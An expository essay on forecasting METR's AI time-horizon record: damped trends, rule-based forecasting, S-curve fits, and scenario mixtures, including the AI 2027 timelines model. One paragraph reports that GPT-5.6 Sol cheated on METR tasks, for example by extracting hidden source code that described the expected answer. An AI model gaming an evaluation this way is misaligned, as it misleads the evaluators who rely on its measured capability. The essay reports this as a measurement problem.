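The 89-day window gives the closest forecast in all three comparisons, and the 197-day window's forecast is too low each time, but this is weaker evidence for the shorter window than it appears. According to Cotra, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three forecasts. The measurements are also record highs, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

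The last row is the least certain. It comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's account of METR's November update. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, so treating the figure as a 50% horizon of about 40 hours is a guess, and METR had added much longer tasks by then. If the guess is right, the outcome is also close to Cotra's 80th percentile, which makes it a moderate miss. Faisal gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is between the doubling times for METR's two faster windows.

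### What METR's numbers can support

All three forecasts for November 2026 lie above 16 hours, the level beyond which METR has called its measurements unreliable since May, so the task suite that produced the trend could not have settled which forecast was right. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that the suite has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. The mix of task types at a given length therefore often shifts the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

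In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut in the starting value lowers all three forecasts by the same proportion, to 15, 30 and 74 hours. This change is small compared with the gaps between the forecasts and does not alter the ranking in the table. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time barely changed in any variation, although a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to stronger people, a possibility ErnestScribbler raises but could not test.

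The choice of curve affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. METR's logistic fit is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A change of method could therefore double the record in the question even if the models did not improve.

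Models that cheat create another problem. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's staff have to decide whether such a run counts as a success, a failure or no result, and a trend line can't predict that decision.

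### Damping the trend

Many statistical forecasts bend the trend towards flat as they go further out. Gardner and McKenzie introduced the standard way to do this in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). Their method keeps a running estimate of the series' level ℓ and its growth per period *b*, giving more weight to recent data, and shrinks the growth by a factor *φ* each period. The forecast *h* periods ahead is

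ŷ = ℓ + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^*h*) *b*

The forecast is a straight line when *φ* = 1, but when *φ* is below 1, the growth added each period shrinks and total growth cannot exceed *bφ*/(1 − *φ*).

Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every 4.2 months, so that *b* is 0.24 doublings a month. With *φ* = 0.95, the forecast 8.4 months later is about 4.5 hours instead of 6, and the horizon never passes about 34 hours. The effect of a given *φ* depends on the length of the period. A monthly *φ* of 0.95 leaves only 54% of the growth rate after a year, so a value that looks mild in monthly data implies a large slowdown by the year after next.

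Damped trends were more accurate on average than undamped linear trends in both the M3 forecasting competition, which had 3,003 series, and the M4 competition, which had 100,000. Many trends in business and economic data fade, and a straight line that overshoots makes its largest errors at long horizons. But those competitions mainly covered business, economic and demographic series, with forecasts of at most 18 months for monthly data and six years for yearly data, so they are weak evidence about a series that doubles every few months. On METR's series, damping would have made the forecasts in the table above worse, since it lowers them and every reading was already higher than the 131-day trend.

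A damped trend slows down from the first period, even if the data show no slowdown. It hedges against an unknown end to growth without requiring the forecaster to estimate a ceiling, as an S-curve does. People also flatten trends when they draw them by eye, sometimes by too much or too little.

### The trend forecast for the end of 2026

Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, METR's 131-day doubling time gave 5.8 hours for the end of the year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time of the 80% horizon itself at 4.2 months, almost the same as METR's figure. Two doublings fit in the 8.4 months to 31 December, so the trend forecast is about 6 hours. If the noise in the 80% series is like that in the 50% series, the error formula gives a factor of about 1.8 either way, or a range of 3.4 to 10.7 hours. The record can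 hardly end the year below 3.1 hours, the value METR reported in May, unless METR revises it.

METR plots each model at its release date, so the doubling time is a rate between release dates, and the forecast should start from the record model's release. If the record model on 20 April was already two months old, the trend should run for 10.4 months, which gives 8.3 hours. This assumes METR can report a new record on the day a model comes out. If the record model on 31 December is also two months old, the releases are again 8.4 months apart and the forecast returns to 6 hours. If it is two weeks old, the forecast is about 7.7 hours.

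The reading of 3.1 hours on 8 May, nearly a full doubling above the trend, shows how much the choice between regression and random walk can matter. A random walk carries the whole jump forward and gives about 11 hours for 31 December. A regression treats most of the jump as noise, so its forecast stays much closer to 6 hours. If half of the jump lasts, the forecast is about 8 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many tests, offers a partial check. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the index grows about 14 points a year, so the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. The rule comes from models that METR had tested, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

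Naam also writes that AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at 80% success inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that horizons converted from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These multiples imply 80% horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours on METR's scale in autumn 2026, both above the 3.4 hours that the expert panel expected. But these horizons are conversions from another test, not METR measurements.

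## Using knowledge of causes to decide how far to trust a trend

Damping slows a trend by formula, whether or not there is a reason to expect it to slow. Rule-based forecasting uses a person's knowledge of the causes to decide how much of the trend to keep. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1992) presented the first version, which had 99 if-then rules. A person describes the series instead of forecasting it directly, and the rules use that description to set the weights on several simple forecasts and the rate of damping.

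### Labelling the causes

Her main input is the causal force. She considers all the known influences on the series, decides which way they will push it on balance over the forecast period, and picks one of six labels.

| Label | Direction if the past trend is up | Direction if the past trend is down | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Unit sales of a product in a growing market |
| Decay | Down | Down | Cost of making computers |
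| Supporting | Up | Down | House prices, perhaps |
| Opposing | Down | Up | A firm's stock of goods relative to its sales |
| Regressing | Towards a known average | Towards a known average | A baseball player's batting average |
| Unknown | None | None | Exchange rates |

Inventories have an opposing force because managers cut them when storage gets expensive and rebuild them when customers have to wait. An ordinary trend forecast assumes a supporting force, since it continues whatever the series has been doing. Yet Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, report that they had not found a supporting force in any of the hundreds of series they had worked with.

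In a contrary series, the label and the past trend point in different directions. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Julian Simon's 1980 bet that the real prices of five metals would not rise over ten years. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich took the bet because prices had been rising. Simon expected better mining, cheaper substitutes and freer trade to push them down, so the label is "decay", and he was right about all five. A standard trend method forecast sharp rises, while the rule-based forecast rose at first and then turned down. But Armstrong and colleagues made both forecasts after Simon had won, and because the five price series cover the same decade, they are closer to one case than to five.

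### From a label to a forecast

The rules combine four methods: the no-change forecast, linear regression, and Holt's and Brown's versions of exponential smoothing. Regression on the whole series gives the long-run trend, while Holt's and Brown's methods put more weight on recent data and give the recent trend. The rules use the causal force and 17 other features, such as whether the long-run trend is statistically significant, whether the series has jumped suddenly and whether the last value looks unusual.

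Collopy and Armstrong got most of the rules by having five forecasting specialists, Armstrong among them, think aloud while they forecast six series. The advice was often vague. One specialist wanted to cut an irregular trend by a "fair amount". The developers first set this at 25% a year, then adjusted it after trying values from 15% to 35%.

Suppose a yearly series has risen steadily, its recent and long-run trends both point up, and the regression line explains 90% of its variation (*R*² = 0.9). For forecasts several years ahead, the rules work roughly as follows:

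1. The trend weights start at 0% for no change, 20% for regression and 40% each for Holt's and Brown's methods. If the force is unknown, 5 points move from regression to no change. If the force runs against both trends, 15 points move to no change.
2. The damping rate *D* starts at zero. An unknown force adds 5%, and so does each trend that runs against the force. The rules then add (1 − *R*²)/6 if the force agrees with the trend, and twice that if it doesn't.
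3. The trend for year *h* is multiplied by (1 − *D*)^(*h* − 1).

If the three trend methods agree on the growth rate, the label alone produces these differences:

| Label | Weight on no change | Damping per year | Trend left in year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0% | 1.7% | 92% |
| Unknown | 5% | 8.3% | 61% |
| Decay | 15% | 13.3% | 42% |

A series that has grown 10% a year would therefore grow by about 9% in the sixth year under the growth label and by about 4% under the decay label. The rules only slow the forecast rise, even when the expert expects a fall.

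### How much accuracy the rules added

Collopy and Armstrong took 126 yearly economic and demographic series from an earlier forecasting competition and held back the last six years of each. They tuned the rules on 36 series and tested them on the other 90 in three batches, retuning after each of the first two. They mainly compared the rules with an equal-weights average of several standard methods.

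Gardner (1999), in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, later ran a damped trend on the same series. He had helped invent that method, so he had a stake in the result, but he did not share the developers' stake in their rules. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the actual value, averaged over the three batches.

| Method | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
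|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.8% | 26.0% |
| Equal-weights average | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| Damped trend alone | 2.8% | 14.8% |
| Rule-based forecasting | 3.0% | 11.9% |

One year ahead, a single damped trend did as well as 99 rules. Six years ahead, the rules did better overall, but mostly because of the second batch, where their error was 9.1% against 16.1% for the damped trend. In the third batch, the damped trend had the lower error, 12.8% against 14.2%. Gardner concluded that neither method was consistently more accurate, and he preferred the simpler one.

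He traced the damped trend's largest misses to a few series that changed direction. The worst miss was for General Motors' sales, which had dipped just before the forecast began and then grew by 250%. Collopy and Armstrong had noticed that the last value, for 1970, looked odd, and learned that a strike had cut the company's sales by 20% that year. One of their rules replaces an odd last value with the average of that value and the forecast made for it a year earlier. Most of the gain came from this correction to one data point and had little to do with the causal force.

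In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) ran the rules on the 104 series whose force they could identify, once with the labels and once with every force set to unknown. Six years ahead, the median error was 19.6% for the equal-weights average, 14.3% for the rules without labels, and 12.5% for the rules with labels. The labels account for about a quarter of the improvement over the average. One year ahead, the labels reduced the error by only 4%.

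The labels helped only when the force was clear. Armstrong and Collopy counted a force as clear if they independently chose the same label, one of them chose it again three months later, and neither was unsure. On the 79 clear series, the labels cut the six-year error by 14%. On the 25 unclear ones, they raised it slightly, though chance could explain that. In a check on 36 series, Armstrong and Collopy agreed on 81% of labels. That is good agreement given that some series had titles as uninformative as "Company Data", but a large majority of the series were growing and had a growth label, which makes agreement easier.

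The rules beat equal weights by the most on series with a significant trend, little noise and no sudden breaks. On series with more than two kinds of instability, the two methods did equally well. These comparisons include the 36 series used for tuning, which probably makes the rules look better than they are.

### Later versions

For the M3 forecasting competition, Adya, Collopy and colleagues (*An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge*, 2000) cut the rules to 64 and treated every causal force as unknown, because many series had vague titles such as "Sales". According to Armstrong and colleagues, this version clearly beat no-change and equal-weights forecasts on yearly data, but did no better than equal weights on quarterly, monthly and other short-period data. The yearly result suggests that the rules can help even without knowledge of causes, as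 the 1993 comparison also found.

Adya and colleagues also checked the original program against the published rules and found ten mismatches. Correcting them did not significantly change the results, which supports the overall finding but suggests that many individual rules matter little. Adya and Lusk (2013), in *Rule Based Forecasting [RBF]*, reduced the system to 12 rules that people apply by hand. Their forecasters' accuracy did not differ significantly from that in similar uses of the longer version.

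### Ignoring a trend that contradicts its causes

Armstrong and Collopy also tested a single rule that works with any trend method, dropping the trend if it contradicts the causal force. On such cases from four new data sets, they compared Holt's method, which extends the recent trend, with a no-change forecast. The table gives the median errors six years ahead, or 18 quarters ahead for the Navy data.

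| Data | Number of forecasts | Trend extended | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease epidemics in China | 95 | 133.0% | 71.8% |
| Unit sales of products | 32 | 28.1% | 18.0% |
| US Navy personnel | 535 | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| Economic and demographic series | 61 | 35.6% | 16.2% |

Dropping the trend cut the error by about 43% on average. But the researchers had no information about the causes behind the Navy numbers, so they assumed an opposing force and counted every Navy forecast as contrary. For the epidemics, they counted a case as contrary whenever growth had begun to slow, which a computer could check. A person chose the labels case by case only for the 93 forecasts in the other two sets. Dropping the trend still cut the error in those sets by 36% and 55%.

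On the 20 contrary series from the original competition, the six-year result depends on the error measure. The median error was 19.9% with the trend and 11.9% without it. But when Armstrong and Collopy divided each error by the error of a no-change forecast and took the geometric mean, forecasts with the trend were 10% more accurate.

Contrary cases made up only about a fifth of the economic forecasts, so the rule would lower the error across all such forecasts by almost 9% six years ahead and by less than 4% one year ahead. That is still worthwhile, because the judgment takes less than a minute per series.

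### Labelling three AI series

Most coders would give a growth label to record training compute, the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI model, because developers have been spending more and chips keep delivering more computation per dollar. But the label shows only a direction, while people mostly disagree about speed. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on the largest training runs to grow far more slowly than Epoch AI did, yet both would have chosen growth. A coder who expects money or electricity to run short might choose opposing or unknown instead, even though a record cannot fall.

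Forecasters can handle such mixed causes by splitting the series. Armstrong and colleagues split deaths on British roads into distance driven, which has a growth force, and deaths per kilometre, which has a decay force. Across this and two related series, splitting reduced the error by 16% in the 150 forecasts that passed a prior test of whether to split, and raised it by 42% in the 75 that failed. The test checks whether each part is as easy to forecast as the whole, because errors in the parts multiply. Training compute can be split into spending and computation per dollar. Coders would probably agree about computation per dollar and disagree mainly about spending.

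A benchmark score that cannot exceed 100% is harder to label. Growth seems the obvious label when the score is 30%, but at 90% one coder might keep growth, another might choose regressing because they treat the ceiling as the value the score tends towards, and a third might choose unknown because the remaining questions could be faulty. The growth label does not account for the ceiling, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that they gave little thought to bounded series.

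The share of unsolved problems is useful to forecast because it has a decay force and can halve repeatedly without going below zero. If a score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, the unsolved share halves from 40% to 20%, and the same trend gives scores of 90% and 95% in the next two years. But on SWE-bench Verified, faulty questions would stop the decline at around 16%, so a forecaster who knew about them would stop labelling the force as decay before then. Armstrong and Collopy describe a similar switch for epidemics, which have a growth force early on and lose it once immunisation begins.

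METR's time horizon would also get a growth label, but coders would disagree about another feature, whether the long-run trend has changed. Someone who thinks growth sped up in 2024 would say yes, and someone who sees only a run of good AI models would say no. A yes shifts 20 percentage points of the long-range weight to the no-change forecast, so judging that growth has sped up makes the combined forecast more cautious.

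For forecasts one year ahead, the rules use only their short-range model, which gives 20% of the trend weight to the long-run trend and 80% to the recent one. METR's doubling time is 197 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Using these as the long-run and recent trends gives a combined doubling time of 100 days. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about 38 hours by early September 2026, close to the work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. This match is weak evidence for the rules because the calculation uses hindsight, the reported figure is rough, and Collopy and Armstrong tuned the weights on yearly economic data.

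### The case for conservatism and its limits

Many of the rules follow one principle, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as being conservative in the face of uncertainty. When the evidence about a trend conflicts, the rules move the forecast towards no change. Armstrong and Kesten Green later broadened this into the Golden Rule of forecasting, which says that forecasts should be conservative, meaning consistent with everything people know about the past and present.

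A trend forecast in the wrong direction is less accurate than a forecast of no change, and its error usually grows with the forecast horizon. Armstrong and colleagues compared the long-run and recent trends in the 126 competition series. In the 109 series where the two trends pointed the same way, Holt's method cut the error by 40% relative to a forecast of no change. In the 17 where they conflicted, it cut the error by only 8%, so a more cautious forecast would have lost little accuracy.

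The objection to staying near the present when causes are unknown is that it also leads forecasters to underestimate trends that continue. In the 84 competition series where the causal force agreed with the trend, Holt's method had about half the error of the no-change forecast. Even in the 22 series where the force was unknown, its error was a third lower.

When Adya and colleagues retuned the later, simplified version of the rules for yearly series with unknown causes, they raised the damping from 5% to 40% a year, which leaves less than 8% of the trend in the sixth year. This improved accuracy on those series. They used lower rates on quarterly and monthly data, but Holt's method still beat the rules over the first few periods, and they suspected that too much damping was one reason.

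The danger is greater for AI, where many series are short. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to improve on a forecast of no change for yearly product sales when a series has fewer than eight observations. Applied to the five METR models in the January table, that rule would have forecast a horizon of 320 minutes indefinitely. By May, METR was reporting a horizon of at least 16 hours.

A defender of the Golden Rule could reply that a flat forecast was not conservative in this sense, since it ignored well-known reasons for growth. That is a fair reading of the rule, but it makes the rule hard to test, because after any inaccurate forecast someone can name knowledge that the forecaster should have used. It also doesn't settle how much to damp a trend when forecasters know its causes but not its speed.

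Noise is one good reason to damp a trend, because an unusually steep measured trend is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. But the forecast should then move towards the typical trend of similar series, which may be close to zero for many business series but probably isn't for measures of AI progress. Uncertainty in both directions, such as doubt about whether growth has sped up, is a reason to widen the forecast range without lowering its centre. The rules can favour the steeper of two measured trends, but they have no label for growth that is about to speed up.

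## Giving probabilities to continued growth and to a slowdown

A forecaster who doubts that a trend will last does not have to damp it. She can leave the trend forecast alone, write a separate forecast for a future in which growth slows, and say how probable she thinks each future is. A mixture forecast combines them into one probability distribution:

*f*(*y*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*y*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*y*)

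Here *fᵢ* is the distribution within scenario *i*, and the weights *wᵢ* are the scenarios' probabilities, which add up to 1.

### Three futures for the METR question

Suppose that on 20 April 2026, with the record 80% time horizon at 1.5 hours, a forecaster writes down three scenarios for the end of the year. The weights and spreads are invented for illustration, except the factor of 1.8, which comes from the error formula for METR's series.

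| Scenario | Weight | Centre for 31 December | Spread either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues, doubling every 4.2 months | 60% | 6 hours | × or ÷ 1.8 |
| Growth halves in speed | 30% | 3 hours | × or ÷ 1.5 |
| Growth stalls | 10% | 1.5 hours | × or ÷ 1.25 |

The spread is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so about two-thirds of each distribution lies within one spread of its median. Even the stall needs some spread, because METR sometimes revises old results.

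Without the spreads, the mean is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 4.65 hours, which matches none of the three scenarios. The median is 6 hours, because that scenario has 60% of the probability.

Adding the spreads raises the mean to about 5.4 hours, because multiplying 6 hours by 1.8 adds more than dividing it by 1.8 subtracts. The median falls to about 4.2 hours, because the lower part of the continued-growth scenario now overlaps the other two scenarios. The distribution peaks at about 1.6 hours, its single most likely value. This peak comes from the stall, the least likely scenario, because the stall's 10% probability is concentrated in a narrow range while the 60% for continued growth is spread over many hours. On a logarithmic scale, the peak moves to about 4 hours.

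The most likely value is therefore a poor summary of a mixture. The median and a range are safer, and here the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 1.7 to 10.6 hours. The mixture also gives the probability of exceeding any threshold. For example, there is about a 61% chance that the record ends the year above 3.4 hours, the expert panel's median forecast.

### How late the bend shows

It would be better to estimate the slowdown from the data than to invent a probability for it, but an S-curve hides its ceiling for a long time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes logistic growth as exponential growth minus a term that starts out tiny:

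d*y*/d*t* = *ky* − *ky*²/*L*

The second term reduces growth by 1% at 1% of the ceiling *L* and by half at half the ceiling. If *E* is the value the pure exponential would have reached, the S-curve's value is *E*/(1 + *E*/*L*), which gives the shortfalls below.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate left | Exponential is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.3 |
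| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

An S-curve that had reached a tenth of its ceiling would have a doubling time of about 146 days, up from METR's 131 but well inside the 95% interval of 107 to 161. At the inflection point, where growth in hours per month peaks, the curve is a factor of two below the exponential, and the mix of METR's tasks can shift a long horizon by at least that much. A single reading therefore can't distinguish the midpoint of an S-curve from steady growth, but several readings can, because the gap is fivefold two of the original doubling times later.

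A fitting program will return a ceiling anyway. If the last few points happen to fall a little low, it will place the bend there.

### The S-curve fitted to METR's series

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-curve by least squares to the 50% horizons of the 15 models in METR's data that had set records, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past, whereas METR's own S-curve had put it far in the future. The new curve's mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. The horizons were a couple of hours at most, so the units must be minutes squared, which makes the typical misses about 5 minutes and 18 minutes.

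Most of that large gap comes from measuring error in raw time. METR fitted its line to minimise error in the logarithms, but the comparison scored it on error in minutes. Suppose one curve puts a 5-minute model at 15 minutes and gets a 137-minute model exactly right, while another gets the 5-minute model right and misses the 137-minute one by 10%. The squared errors are 100 and 188, so the first curve scores better, although it was wrong by a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, the second curve's squared error is more than a hundred times smaller. Using raw error makes the fit depend almost entirely on the latest few models, where a short run of modest gains can look like a bend.

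The noise in METR's horizons is proportional, so an estimate can be too high or too low by some factor. This favours measuring error in the logarithm of the horizon. Raw error is defensible for someone who cares about hours and only about recent models.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves minimise different losses and so are not directly comparable, that both comparisons are in-sample (scored on the data used for the fit), and that their models have more parameters. They also fitted a very flexible spline, a curve made of joined polynomial pieces. Its error was 511.80, worse than that of METR's straight line, because they had fitted it to the models' successes and failures on tasks and not to the horizons. The ranking therefore reflects the loss each curve was fitted to minimise at least as much as the curve's shape.

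The paper's abstract says that the data do not support exponential growth, though it also gives the aim as showing how fragile existing forecasts are. The body makes a weaker claim, that a plateau is similarly well supported and continued exponential growth is plausible. The weaker claim is correct, and the table of shortfalls above shows why. The abstract's stronger claim doesn't follow from an in-sample fit.

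They also asked for later data to decide between the models, and some is now available. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. Theirs reached that point in June 2025, so it was above half its ceiling when GPT-5 was released in August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the task set they used. Even if all of the curve's error fell on GPT-5, the curve was at most about 2 hours 37 minutes at that date, which limits its ceiling to a little over 5 hours. METR's newer task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by as much gives about 8 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 or more in May. Faisal's account suggests roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include 8 hours, so that estimate alone would not rule out the curve, but the three figures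 together do.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Reasoning here means training a model to work through long chains of intermediate steps, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in September 2024. The fit put the base curve's inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve's in June 2026. The combined model tracked METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Starting from GPT-5's horizon and doubling every seven months gives roughly 7 hours by then, or 10 on the newer tasks, so the May reading was already above both forecasts.

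The idea behind it is still useful for choosing weights. They prove a theorem about the product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − *α*) × σ(*x* − 2*α*) × … × σ(*x* − *kα*)

where σ is the standard S-curve and *α* is the gap between inflections. The growth rate of ln *f* is the sum of the terms 1 − σ(*x* − *iα*), and each term falls from 1 to 0 as its technology passes its inflection. The growth rate is thus roughly the number of technologies that still have room to improve. With a fixed list of technologies, growth slows in steps, and a logarithmic plot bends down. METR's plot has bent up since 2024, which suggests that something joined the list. On this view the probability of a slowdown is the probability that nothing else joins it soon, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

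In a later statistical critique, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian use data up to Claude Mythos Preview and dispute how METR estimates the horizons, but they do not challenge the horizons' exponential growth over time.

### Weights in the AI 2027 forecast

The best-known mixture of growth scenarios underlies *AI 2027*, a story-like scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then gave weights to three kinds of growth: exponential, where the doubling time stays constant; faster than exponential, where each doubling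 takes 10% less time than the one before; and slower than exponential, where each takes 10% more.

They also disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central value was 10 years of work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The dates below use only the central values and leave out the model's other parts, such as AI speeding up AI research.

| Shape of growth | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Date for 10 years | Date for 1.5 months |
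|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than exponential | 45% | 40% | Spring 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| Exponential | 45% | 50% | Spring 2031 | Late 2028 |
| Slower than exponential | 10% | 10% | 2039 | Early 2031 |

For Lifland's target, the two main shapes give dates three years apart. In the faster shape, the doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months, which never total more than 45 months, so the projected horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 whatever the target. In Ord's terms, this growth is proportional to the horizon raised to a power of about 1.15, and any power above 1 leads to a vertical asymptote. He shows that growth can also outrun every exponential without a vertical asymptote, for example when it is proportional to *y* log *y*. "Faster than exponential" therefore covers very different forecasts, and a 45% weight on it is not very informative until the forecaster specifies which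 one.

The mixture's most likely value can be far from its median. In the first version of this method, Lifland's most likely year was 2026 and his median was August 2027. After he revised the method in May 2025, his most likely year was 2027 and his median was February 2029.

A blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique that June. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal objected that the model gave too much weight to faster-than-exponential growth, that many different curves fit the past data, and that the model fitted earlier data badly when run backwards. The project accepted several points and blamed the poor backward fit largely on a bug. Fixing it alone moved the median by nine months. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to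 November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The disputed weight was a small part of this. In the May revision, Lifland replaced the fixed probability of faster growth with one that rises as horizons get longer, which moved the median by five months. A better treatment of diminishing returns in software research moved it by 13 months.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, said the weight should have been above 45%. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a trend can reach in finite time only by accelerating. This depends on defining the horizon relative to people. METR uses the AI's absolute success rate, and Lifland and Jurkovic had already noted that if this rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon never becomes infinite. The project's other argument,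 that going from 1,000 to 2,000 years takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, concerns tasks far longer than any METR measures. Neither argument is much help in forecasting the next eight months.

### Later models and the forecasters' own departures

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's next model, which forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The shape of growth matters as much in this model. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, faster-than-exponential growth gave 2029 and plain exponential growth gave 2034. Exponential growth with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. Changing either the time window or the growth shape moves the forecast by four or five years, and METR's chart can defensibly be read either way.

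The model builds slower growth into its inputs rather than giving a slowdown scenario its own probability, on the grounds that chip production, investment, energy and hiring will run into limits. With Lifland's settings, lower projections for computing power and staff delayed the projected arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year. The 2025 model had simply halved the growth rate of computing power from 2029.

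In December 2025, Kokotajlo judged a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not, because he attributed the faster growth since 2024 to a scaling-up of reinforcement learning that he thought could not continue at that pace. METR's measurements have shown no slowdown since then, though his window runs to the end of 2027.

Each of these forecasters gives an "all-things-considered" forecast in addition to the model's output. The differences between the two are a few examples of how a model's makers adjust its output using their own judgment.

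| When | Forecaster | Model | Own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2027 and 2028 (two methods) | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | 2027 (both methods) | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2029 | 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | 60% and 80% |

Every adjustment in the table moves the forecast later. Lifland said he adjusted for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He thinks his 2030 forecast has held up better than the model's 2028, though the event hasn't happened yet. Meanwhile, evidence has favored earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August, Kokotajlo was no longer adjusting his forecast later, and it was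 a month earlier than the model's.

In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead cut a probability from 90% to 80%, which is equivalent to giving about 11% to a scenario in which the milestone doesn't arrive by 2035 for reasons the model leaves out. The cut from 70% to 60% implies about 14%. Writing down the extra scenario and its cause would let other people argue with it. Halstead names some possible causes, including that AI's judgment and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill.

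In the August update, each forecaster also weights three ways of deciding how capable an automated coder must be, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue, or how much AI speeds up programmers. The three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But they share the same model of how capabilities grow, and the same people chose the settings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be. The AI Futures Project also concedes that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

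These forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they give no weight to governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. Nguyen and Fithian note that the prospect of such a slowdown was front-page news in the United States by the summer of 2026. A forecast of the actual date needs to include a scenario for a deliberate slowdown. A forecast of METR's record also needs a scenario in which companies withhold models, because METR can't publish horizons for those models.

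### Updating the weights on the May reading

To update her weights with Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies each scenario's weight by the probability of the new evidence under that scenario, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Here the evidence is METR's reading of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, which meant the year-end record would almost certainly be at least 3.1 hours.

| Scenario | Old weight | Chance it gave to 3.1 hours or more | Product | New weight |
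|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 60% | 87% | 0.522 | 79% |
| Half speed | 30% | 47% | 0.140 | 21% |
| Stall | 10% | 0.06% | 0.0001 | About 0% |

The median of the mixture rises from 4.2 to about 5.8 hours. This update ignores how early the reading came, only 18 days after the starting date. Under the random walk fitted to METR's five models, a rise this large in 18 days would have a probability of about 1 in 300,000 if growth continued, and less in the other scenarios. The rule would then give continued growth 91%. But such low probabilities in every scenario probably mean that the spread was too narrow for a record that moves in jumps. With a spread of 0.8 doublings for those 18 days, the weights change only slightly, to 63%, 28% and 9%.

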